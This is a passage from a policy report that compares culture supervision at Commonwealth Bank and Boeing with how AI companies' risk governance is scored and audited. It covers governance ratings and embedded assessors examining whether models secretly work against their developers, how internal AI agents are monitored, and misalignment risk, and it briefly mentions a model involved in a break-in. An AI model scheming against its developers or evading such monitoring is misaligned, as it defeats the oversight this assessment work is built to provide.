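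The two texts differ more in who uses them. The Financial Stability Board (2014) wrote its guidance for supervisors who already met regularly with a bank's directors. Julie Dickson, the Canadian supervisor who chaired the group behind it, said at its publication that it would help supervisors form a view of a bank's culture and intervene before bad habits became established. The Code's indicators are for the companies themselves, and nobody yet has the job of visiting those companies to check whether they meet them.

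Under the guidance, supervisors assessing a bank are supposed to consider its willingness to document its culture. So a bank that writes well about its culture could look better than one whose staff speak up freely but whose managers have written little down.

### How the Commonwealth Bank inquiry worked

In 2017 AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that combats money laundering, sued the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for repeatedly breaching the law. The case followed scandals going back to 2008, including mis-sold loans, fees for financial advice that customers never received, and insurance that used an outdated definition of a heart attack. On 28 August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

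APRA appointed three people to run the Commonwealth Bank inquiry. John Laker had chaired APRA for 11 years until 2014, Graeme Samuel had chaired the competition regulator, and Jillian Broadbent was a company director who had sat on the central bank's board. APRA staff, some of them full-time, did much of the fieldwork with consultants from Oliver Wyman. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) describes what the team collected in a little over six months.

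| Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|
| Interviews by the panel | 15 current and former directors, chief executives and group executives |
| Interviews by the team | More than 75 senior employees, from all three lines |
| Interviews about behaviour at the top | 11 members of the executive committee, with the answers anonymised |
| Focus groups | 11 confidential sessions of 90 minutes, with about 110 managers chosen at random |
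| Staff survey | 61 questions to nearly 10,000 people, of whom about 6,000 replied |
| Documents | More than 10,000, including board papers, minutes, audit reports and emails |

The team compared these sources, which made it harder for any one group to control what the team concluded. If minutes show that a committee let the same deadline slip four times, a focus group can explain why nobody at the meetings complained.

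The panel's evidence had gaps. The survey went only to the executive team and the top five layers of the bank, so it left out junior staff. About 4,000 people did not reply, and they may include people who distrusted the exercise. The bank cooperated fully with interviews and the survey, but for many of its repair programmes it did not produce the plans, budgets and risk registers that the panel requested. The panel took this as a sign of poor project management.

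### What the panel found about risk staff

Commonwealth Bank had come through the financial crisis well and led its rivals on many financial measures. The panel concluded that this success had "dulled the senses of the institution". People believed the bank was well run and naturally cautious, so they paid less attention to signs that it was not. Safety experts in other industries consider "chronic unease" healthy, but the panel found "chronic ease" at the bank.

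Risk staff lost influence at the bank for three reasons. The bank had not yet lost much money from operational or compliance failures. Its risk function concentrated on financial risks, such as borrowers not repaying. Its framework for other risks was better designed than implemented, and its compliance team had too few people and too little experience. The first reason could easily apply to an AI company whose launches have all gone well.

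The panel also blamed some of the bank's more appealing habits. Colleagues trusted each other and liked to agree, which reduced criticism and slowed decisions. They usually meant well, but they gave great weight to good intentions and too readily used them to excuse bad results. This raises a problem for OpenAI's reporting policy, which asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well.

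The bank's pay decisions did little to correct these problems. Until AUSTRAC sued, senior managers lost little pay when risks turned into harm, and the bank imposed few consequences on anyone for late fixes.

Several of the panel's 35 recommendations tried to give risk staff more standing:

- The chief risk officers of business units should be independent enough to challenge the business.
- The head of compliance should have direct access to the board, and the board's risk committee should approve any appointment or removal.
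- The chief risk officer should give the board a full risk assessment to use when it sets executives' pay.
- Good risk management should be able to raise a person's pay, and serious misconduct should let the bank take pay back.

The second recommendation would matter most to the employee with the Tuesday deadline, because it would stop a chief executive who wanted the launch from quietly removing the person who objected.

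### The capital charge and the repair plan

APRA added A$1 billion (US$753 million) to Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital requirement in response to the findings, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The bank kept the money, so this was not a fine, but capital from shareholders costs a bank more than borrowing does. At an illustrative difference of six percentage points a year, the extra requirement would cost the bank A$60 million a year for as long as it lasted.

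On 1 May 2018, APRA (2018) published the findings and accepted an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that a regulator can enforce in court. Commonwealth Bank (2018) had to agree an action plan with APRA within 60 days, with a timeline and a named executive responsible for each item. It also had to appoint an APRA-approved independent reviewer to report on progress every three months.

Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had completed the plan, by which time the reviewer, Promontory Australia, had delivered 13 reports. APRA had already halved the capital charge on 20 November 2020, and it removed the rest in 2022. Removing the charge in stages gave the bank a continuing reason to finish the plan, which a single fine would not have done.

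Commonwealth Bank states that it has addressed all 35 recommendations in full. A reviewer can confirm some changes by reading the bank's rules, such as the one on removing the head of compliance, but it is harder to confirm whether executives now welcome criticism. The best evidence of that would be to ask the same layers of staff the same 61 questions and publish their answers beside those from 2018.

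The inquiry also came late. Commonwealth Bank had started work on the three lines model in 2010 and was still working on it in 2018. APRA supervised the bank throughout but ordered a full examination of its culture only after another agency had sued the bank. The terms of reference did not cover APRA's own role, and the panel would have been badly placed to judge it because it included APRA's former chair and relied on APRA staff.

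### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

Boeing has gone further than any bank or AI company in giving risk staff a formal duty to outsiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees do part of its certification work. Congress has allowed such delegation since the 1920s, and Boeing has held its current type of authorisation since 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, act for the FAA.

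In outline, the system works like this:

1. Boeing engineers design a part and gather evidence that it meets a safety rule.
2. A unit member examines the evidence, witnesses tests where necessary, and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the part complies.
3. FAA staff oversee the unit, and Boeing audits its members every year.

While doing this work, a unit member is legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must keep other duties and outside pressure from interfering. But Boeing still employs and pays the unit member, so their position is much like that of an AI company's risk assessor, except for the added legal duty.

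After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an independent review of how well this was working. The expert panel completed its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024. The panel included FAA employees and NASA specialists in safety culture. Over about a year, they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven staff surveys by the company and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people from Boeing and the FAA. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

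### Retaliation and interference at Boeing

By then Boeing had tried to protect the unit's members. In 2021 it separated the unit's administration from its design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it created an ombudsperson to hear members' complaints. The panel accepted that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still punish someone through their salary or their place in the ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs).

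Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or they received new assignments they had not asked for. A manager could do either without leaving evidence that would satisfy a court. Although the reporting line had changed, some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones.

The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work in the unit. The panel saw this as a possible conflict of interest and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the unit from these audits. That change would bring the audits closer to the bank rule that business managers should not influence the pay of the people who check them.

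Reporting channels had a similar problem, because a manager with authority over pay and discipline could end up investigating a safety report from their own staff. Some employees hesitated to report for that reason. Boeing had launched an internal reporting portal, Speak Up, in 2019, but interviewees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone recorded those conversations or followed up on them.

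Executives had only a modest financial reason to fix this, because product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. In August 2023, Boeing also changed the statement "we make safety our top priority" in its 2022 safety policy to "safety is our foundation". The change in wording may not matter much, but it does matter that Boeing could produce no measures of whether its efforts to instil a commitment to safety in the unit were working.

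The panel worked under restrictions that the Australian inquiry did not report. Members signed non-disclosure agreements with both Boeing and the FAA, which kept proprietary information out of their findings and stopped them from using assistants to review the documents. Every request went through two contacts at Boeing. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and employees seemed to treat the interviews as an audit. People in that position are more likely to hold back than to exaggerate, so the accounts of retaliation are probably not inflated. But the panel did not publish how many such accounts it heard, so its findings do not show how common retaliation was.

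### What the FAA has changed since

In September 2024 the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA promised to track each one to completion.

Some of the seven concerned the regulator's own conduct. FAA employees described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. An employee who resists pressure from the company needs the regulator to take the same position, and the panel asked for a policy requiring FAA managers to consult their own specialists before making such agreements.

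The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX jets in 2019 and 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This lets the FAA regularly compare whether Boeing finds as many faults in its weeks as FAA inspectors find in theirs. The comparison doesn't show whether the people signing the certificates feel safer refusing to sign, and there appears to be no public follow-up to the panel's interviews as of early December 2026.

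### What an AI regulator could do

| | APRA at Commonwealth Bank | Expert panel at Boeing | EU AI Office | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to staff | Interviews, focus groups and a large survey | Interviews at every level, some after a briefing by company lawyers | A whistleblower tool; its main powers cover documents and models, not interviews | Reports from workers; subpoenas during an investigation |
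| Time in the company | A little over six months | About a year, with 11 weeks of interviews at six sites or online | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Binding remedies | Capital charge and enforceable undertaking | None of its own; the FAA can withdraw delegated work | Corrective measures, limits on market access, and fines of up to 3% of turnover | Penalties of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53, and lawsuits |

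On paper, the AI Office's remedies are at least as severe as APRA's, but it would have difficulty getting evidence that could justify using them. It can request the results of a company's staff survey, but it has no obvious way to run its own survey if it distrusts those results.

Both inquiries also depended on the companies' cooperation. Commonwealth Bank voluntarily handed over its documents and arranged the interviews, and Boeing supplied what the panel asked for on agreed terms. Both had good reasons to help, since APRA sets a bank's capital requirement and Boeing relies on the FAA to certify its aircraft. An AI company that wanted to stay on good terms with the AI Office might also agree to interviews, particularly if it had signed the Code. A company that expected to do badly might refuse and wait to see whether the office would go to court.

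APRA also had the advantage of being able to raise the bank's capital requirement over concerns about how it managed risk, without proving that the culture had broken a law. The AI Office would probably have to prove a breach of Article 55. It also has nothing quite like the extra capital requirement, which stays in place while the problem does and falls as the company fixes it. The closest equivalent would be a limit on market access that the office eased in stages.

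Staff time would be a constraint even if companies cooperated fully. If two officials each spent a day on every interview, including preparation and notes, ninety interviews would take 180 working days. Doing the same at ten AI companies would take 1,800 working days, or about eight people working for a year. These figures exclude the time needed for the documents, the survey and the focus groups. The AI Office could manage this kind of review for one or two companies at a time, which is roughly how APRA used it.

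### When culture supervision becomes paperwork

Boeing's safety management system is an example of how a company can satisfy a regulator without changing what most employees do. Such a system is a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards across a company. When the FAA first consulted on these systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected only small benefits and preferred a voluntary approach. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing promised to adopt one, and in 2020 the FAA accepted that the commercial aircraft division's system met its standards. In 2024, the FAA panel found that Boeing had written the system's documents to comply with the requirements, and that the average employee could not learn their own role from them. Boeing counted how many people had finished the training but did not measure what they had learned.

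Supervisors had noticed many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023. Starling Insights reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory issues when it failed, most of them in governance and controls, and that it answered supervisors' findings with box-ticking. Starling has a commercial interest in assessing culture, so it gains if readers conclude that supervisors need better tools. But 31 unresolved issues are a problem whoever reports them, and they suggest that supervisors needed to make the bank fix a few known problems more than they needed to find new ones.

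Supervisors have given several reasons for holding back from assessing culture. They can't reduce it to a ratio, as they can capital, and many are unsure how far their authority goes. International standards offer limited help. Starling Insights points out that the Basel Committee's 2024 core principles for bank supervision mention culture 12 times but provide no central method for assessing it.

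One participant in the stocktake by Starling Insights said that some supervisors ignore a cultural problem because they fear that their superiors won't support them, while others go straight to enforcement because they fear blame for doing less. Both skip the step that might solve the problem, a long and uncomfortable conversation with the company. The participant also saw a problem of fairness, since a bank whose rivals behave the same way will ask why the supervisor singled it out. An AI company would have the same complaint if the AI Office examined it alone.

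In July 2024 the ECB published a draft guide for consultation to set out its expectations more fully. It had concluded that banks' progress on governance and risk culture had "not generally been sufficient", according to Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). The ECB (2024) promised to use all its supervisory tools on problems that banks had not fixed.

After receiving more than 1,000 comments on the draft guide, the ECB (2026) announced on 26 June that it would replace the draft with a report on good practices in the first quarter of 2027. The change was part of a wider review that discontinued about 40 of some 130 supervisory publications. Writing on behalf of the ECB's supervisors in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026) says that a bank may adopt none of the good practices and still comply with the law, if its own arrangements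 suit its risks. He adds that departing from a guide should not by itself lead a supervisor to act.

Elderson denies that this lowers the standard, and argues that bad governance is often the earliest and most reliable sign that a bank is heading for trouble. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a detailed checklist encourages banks to just tick boxes, and supervisors who have to explain the underlying risk may examine each bank more closely. But good practices are easier for banks to ignore than expectations. A bank that wants to keep its risk officer weak can now more easily argue that the arrangement suits its business, and the supervisor needs better evidence to disagree. The AI Office is in a similar position under Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, because the measure's indicators are only examples.

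Trained specialists can supply some of that evidence. Another supervisor told Starling Insights about working in 2012 and 2013 with the Dutch central bank, which was already using behavioural science specialists to study banks. One of them spent two months on a pilot at one institution and gave new insights into how well it managed risk. The supervisor called the pilot "a phenomenal exercise" and later set up a group for this kind of work.

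## How AI companies have been assessed so far

No AI company is publicly known to have gone through an inquiry like those at Commonwealth Bank and Boeing. Outsiders have mostly graded the documents that companies publish. Since early 2026 a few independent assessors have also worked inside the companies, mainly to study the models.

### Taking a governance score apart

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index, along with a score sheet on risk governance at five companies. The sheet is unsigned but almost certainly by the non-profit SaferAI, because its criteria and their numbering match those in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI released in December 2025.

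It has 20 criteria in six groups. Anthropic came first with 48%, which breaks down like this:

| Group | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 7.0 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 47.9 |

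The culture group has three equally weighted criteria: tone from the top, risk culture and "speak-up culture". On speak-up culture Anthropic scored 90% and OpenAI 1%, the widest gap between the two on the whole sheet. Its effect on the governance score is

89 × 1/3 × 10% ≈ 3 points.

If Anthropic had also scored 1% on whether its staff can speak up, its total would have dropped from 48% to 45%, and it would still have come first. Those three points are almost a third of its lead over OpenAI, which scored 38% overall. But someone who saw only the two totals could not tell that one company had scored almost nothing on this measure.

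There is a reasonable case for giving culture a low weight, because it is the hardest of the six subjects to judge from documents and a low weight limits the effect of a misjudgment. But none of the 20 criteria mentions pay, so a company could apparently get full marks for governance even if it paid its risk staff a bonus for every launch.

OpenAI's score of 1% is also odd, since the company was then the only leading developer with a published whistleblowing policy. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI graded the companies' safety frameworks and gave little or no credit for other documents. Anthropic's promises about reporting were in its framework, the RSP, while most of OpenAI's were elsewhere.

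### How SaferAI graded 12 frameworks

For the December 2025 study, SaferAI's researchers graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas, including risk governance. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial coverage and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Higher marks require more detail. Firm promises ("we will") score better than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

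The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 7%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework. This is a conflict of interest much like the one risk staff face when they assess their colleagues' work, though it doesn't mean that G42's score was too high.

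No company scored above 50% on whether anyone can challenge management. OpenAI scored 50% for its Safety Advisory Group, although the company's leaders can also decide without the group. Anthropic scored 25% because it asks for feedback but has no permanent body whose job is to disagree.

The graders had little evidence on which to base their marks for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for promising to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early signs of danger and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, which is useful but has nothing to do with whether the employee in the example could delay Tuesday's launch. xAI also got 50%, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

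Some marks also changed even though the documents apparently had not. OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025 at both gradings, yet its mark for having people who can challenge management fell from 75% in July to 50% in December. Anthropic's mark for reporting risks to senior managers and the board rose from 50% to 75%. The graders may have changed their minds or counted different documents the first time. Either way, a 25-point difference on a single criterion doesn't mean much.

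### What published text can show about culture

The graders score a subject 0% if the framework leaves it out, as if the company did nothing about it. Google DeepMind scored 0% for speak-up culture in July 2025, but a few months later it reported the strongest whistleblowing deadlines of any company surveyed. If that is accurate, the graders gave 0% to a company with a working whistleblowing channel.

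SaferAI's researchers accept that a company with good unpublished practices can score below one that merely writes well, but they answer that their criteria cover practices a company ought to publish. Scoring companies on what they publish is a fair test of accountability, since outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they have never seen, but it is a much weaker test of culture.

Scores based on written frameworks can also overstate what a company does. The researchers point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. They also calculated that a company would score 75% on governance if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. A company with the median score could therefore gain 55 percentage points just by copying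 text from other companies' frameworks.

The copying would carry some legal risk, because SB 53 lets California penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. A framework's text is therefore evidence about culture mainly because it shows which promises a company is willing to be held to. Comparing versions is also informative, because staff will probably notice if a company deletes a promise to protect people who report problems.

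But the worst problems may not appear in public documents. In April 2024, a rater could have read everything OpenAI had published without learning about its exit agreements, which bound signers to secrecy.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

For its newest index, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute combined public documents with companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed.

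Three of the four indicators in the governance domain concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The fourth is the company's structure and mandate. Channels for raising concerns therefore probably count for much more here than in SaferAI's sheet, but again no indicator covers pay.

| Company | Risk governance, July 2025 | Culture part of that score | Risk governance, December 2025 | Governance and accountability, summer 2026 |
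|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 63% | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 38% | 12% | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 7% | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 15% | 3% | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 23% | 50% | 16% | F |

Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed. xAI fell from third of these five companies to last, but the columns measure different things, so the table doesn't show that its governance worsened sharply within a year.

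The institute's recommendations partly explain the grades. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without top executives' agreement, and it recommended an executive risk officer and independent audits there. It found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

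The survey lets companies get credit for unpublished practices, but the institute has to rely on their own accounts of those practices. The four companies with the best governance grades all returned the survey. Of the other five, only Z.ai did. Companies that respond may be better run, or their answers may have given reviewers more practices to credit.

The reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so their grades do not reflect Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the three dismissals at OpenAI or David Robinson's essay about OpenAI's culture. The next set of grades may show whether those events affect a company's grade even if its documents have not changed.

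### Assessors who work inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who usually works in a company's offices and has access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data.

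In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they use company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require some redactions.

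In September, OpenAI set out its own principles for assessors. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are public in some detail, through Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

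| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, on company equipment in the company's offices | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
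| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees said | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the assessor say that redactions affected its report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
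| Subject | In its first reports, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research and the risks of that | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

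AI evaluators depend less on money from the companies they assess than Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably stop working with a company without endangering its budget. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess.

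Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is harder to call independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce's terms also give OpenAI's directors a source of information besides the company's executives. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

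### Whether anyone is looking at culture, pay or retaliation

All four assessments at OpenAI are about models and the systems for testing and monitoring them. None is publicly described as covering how the company pays its risk staff, how it treats people who object, or what happens to their objections.

Anthropic's promise is wider. In a text quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei says part of the evaluators' job is to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". That could include checking whether staff feedback on a Risk Report reached the board unedited, as the RSP requires. METR's published work at the company has so far dealt with model risk.

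The rules on talking to staff matter most for culture. Suppose the employee with the Tuesday deadline works at OpenAI and wants to tell Apollo Research that a manager left out the unclear test result. According to NPR, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. An employee who is afraid of the manager would probably not pursue the conversation. SB 53 would not protect it.

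Approved employees could speak more freely, but Apollo could publish what they said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

The rule makes sense for technical facts, because one engineer may misunderstand how a system works and a false claim in a published report could do harm. It works badly for evidence about culture, because the company would have to vouch for an account of its own misconduct. Much of this evidence is also about what employees believe. If 40 employees think that asking for a delay would damage their careers, that is a serious finding whether or not they are right, but nobody could confirm it from log files.

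Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. By comparison, the inquiry team at Commonwealth Bank picked managers for its focus groups at random.

These arrangements could be extended to culture without a new kind of access. Charnock and colleagues list interviews, questionnaires, meetings and messaging channels among the ways to gather information, and these are most of what APRA's panel used. But the minimum scope they recommend is technical, covering the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of its models. They chose these areas partly because assessors can already make progress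 on them. Assessing culture would also require different skills, such as running focus groups, which researchers who test models for deception may lack.

### What access added at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports several times, with different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own later tests of the model, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone.

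METR found a small flaw in Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about their use of the model. The summary counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". This may well have been an honest mistake, but nobody had corrected it before the report went to METR. The employee in the example faces the same temptation to report "not yet known" as "low risk".

The October 2026 review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but was done without that access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but redacted nothing.

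The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Even modest access to unpublished material changed their view, because examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than it did in that version.

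A board needs to know why a risk is judged low as much as it needs the judgment itself. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the model is weak, it has to be assessed again each time the model improves. Directors who heard only that METR agreed with the company would not know which reason applied, and an executive who wanted to reassure them might well tell them nothing more.

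METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Here an outsider saw the evidence and reported publicly that the case was borderline, whereas a company that judges its own thresholds can decide such a case in its own favour without telling anyone it was close.

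Greater access also led to much heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a subject this sensitive. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently.

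Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the assessor, and Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to deserve that trust. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Finding independent assessors is difficult because the people who know a company best have often worked there. Joe Benton, for example, moved from Anthropic to METR.

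METR has just published criticism of Anthropic's reports, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, though doing so would do some harm to its reputation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The audit is mandatory, but each developer hires its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

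## How an auditor could test each property

An AI company's auditor has to decide what evidence to examine, regardless of who hires them. Past attempts to judge risk culture relied on very different kinds of evidence, some of which a company could distort much more easily than others.

| Case | Main evidence | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Auditors' readings and unannounced repeat readings | Cleaning up for a day, if it knew when the visit would come |
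| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leaked documents and the chief executive's statement | Hardly at all, once Vox had the documents |
| Commonwealth Bank | Minutes, interviews, focus groups and a survey | Failing to produce documents |
| Boeing | Interviews, documents and earlier staff surveys | Briefing staff before their interviews |
| Resignations of 2026 | Accounts by people who had left | Using confidentiality terms to keep out the details |
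| Governance ratings | Published frameworks and companies' own answers | Writing better documents |
| METR at Anthropic | Unpublished evidence about model risk | Choosing what to show and what to redact |

The firmest findings came from comparing two records of the same thing made by people with different interests. In Gujarat, the comparison was between the auditor's reading and the repeat measurement. At OpenAI, it was between Sam Altman's account of the exit agreements and the agreements themselves. An auditor at an AI company can do much of the work the same way.

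### What published standards provide

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Auditing Culture* (second edition) lists records that an auditor should ask for, including exit interviews, cases where managers overrode a control, rules for escalating risks, pay policies and committee minutes. The guide describes three approaches. Auditors can add questions about culture to every audit, test a few important processes closely, or work down from the board to individual employees. Testing a few processes would suit an AI company best, because the release decision is a single process with records at most stages, and it determines how an employee's doubts are handled before a release.

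From 15 December 2026, auditors who follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards must also apply its *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) when an audit covers behaviour. The companion *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) focuses on observable choices rather than the vague subject of culture. Its warning signs include decisions that nobody effectively challenged and punishment for honest mistakes. The requirement binds auditors, not companies, so it changes nothing at a developer without an internal audit team.

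An auditor could test concern channels against the international standard ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), which divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding reports. Its definition of harm to a whistleblower includes bad performance ratings, changed duties, isolation, and failure to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Action over a whistleblower's performance falls outside the definition only if it is unrelated to the report. An auditor looking at a whistleblower's bad review would therefore ask whether the manager would have written the same review without the report.

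*Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), a framework from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, sets out the figures a company should collect about its whistleblowing channel.

Many of the records in the table below come from these guides. The comparison of drafts, the paired test reports, the calculation about shares and the later interviews with staff who have left are this report's own proposals. No AI company is publicly known to have gone through them.

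| Property | Records to request | People to interview | Sign of failure | How a company could fake a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open challenge | Comments on drafts, requests for delay, minutes of release decisions | Assessors who objected and the executives who decided | Objections reach the decision-maker too late or get no answer | Staging small objections that managers gladly accept |
| Protected concern channels | Case files, survey answers, later reviews and pay of people who reported | Reporters, investigators, and staff who considered reporting | Few staff know the channel, or reporters' careers stall | Counting trivial complaints as safety reports |
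| Independent risk staff | First and final drafts, organisation charts, transfers and dismissals | Assessors, their managers and people who have left | Edits lower the stated risk and no new evidence explains them | Agreeing on the conclusion before anyone writes a draft |
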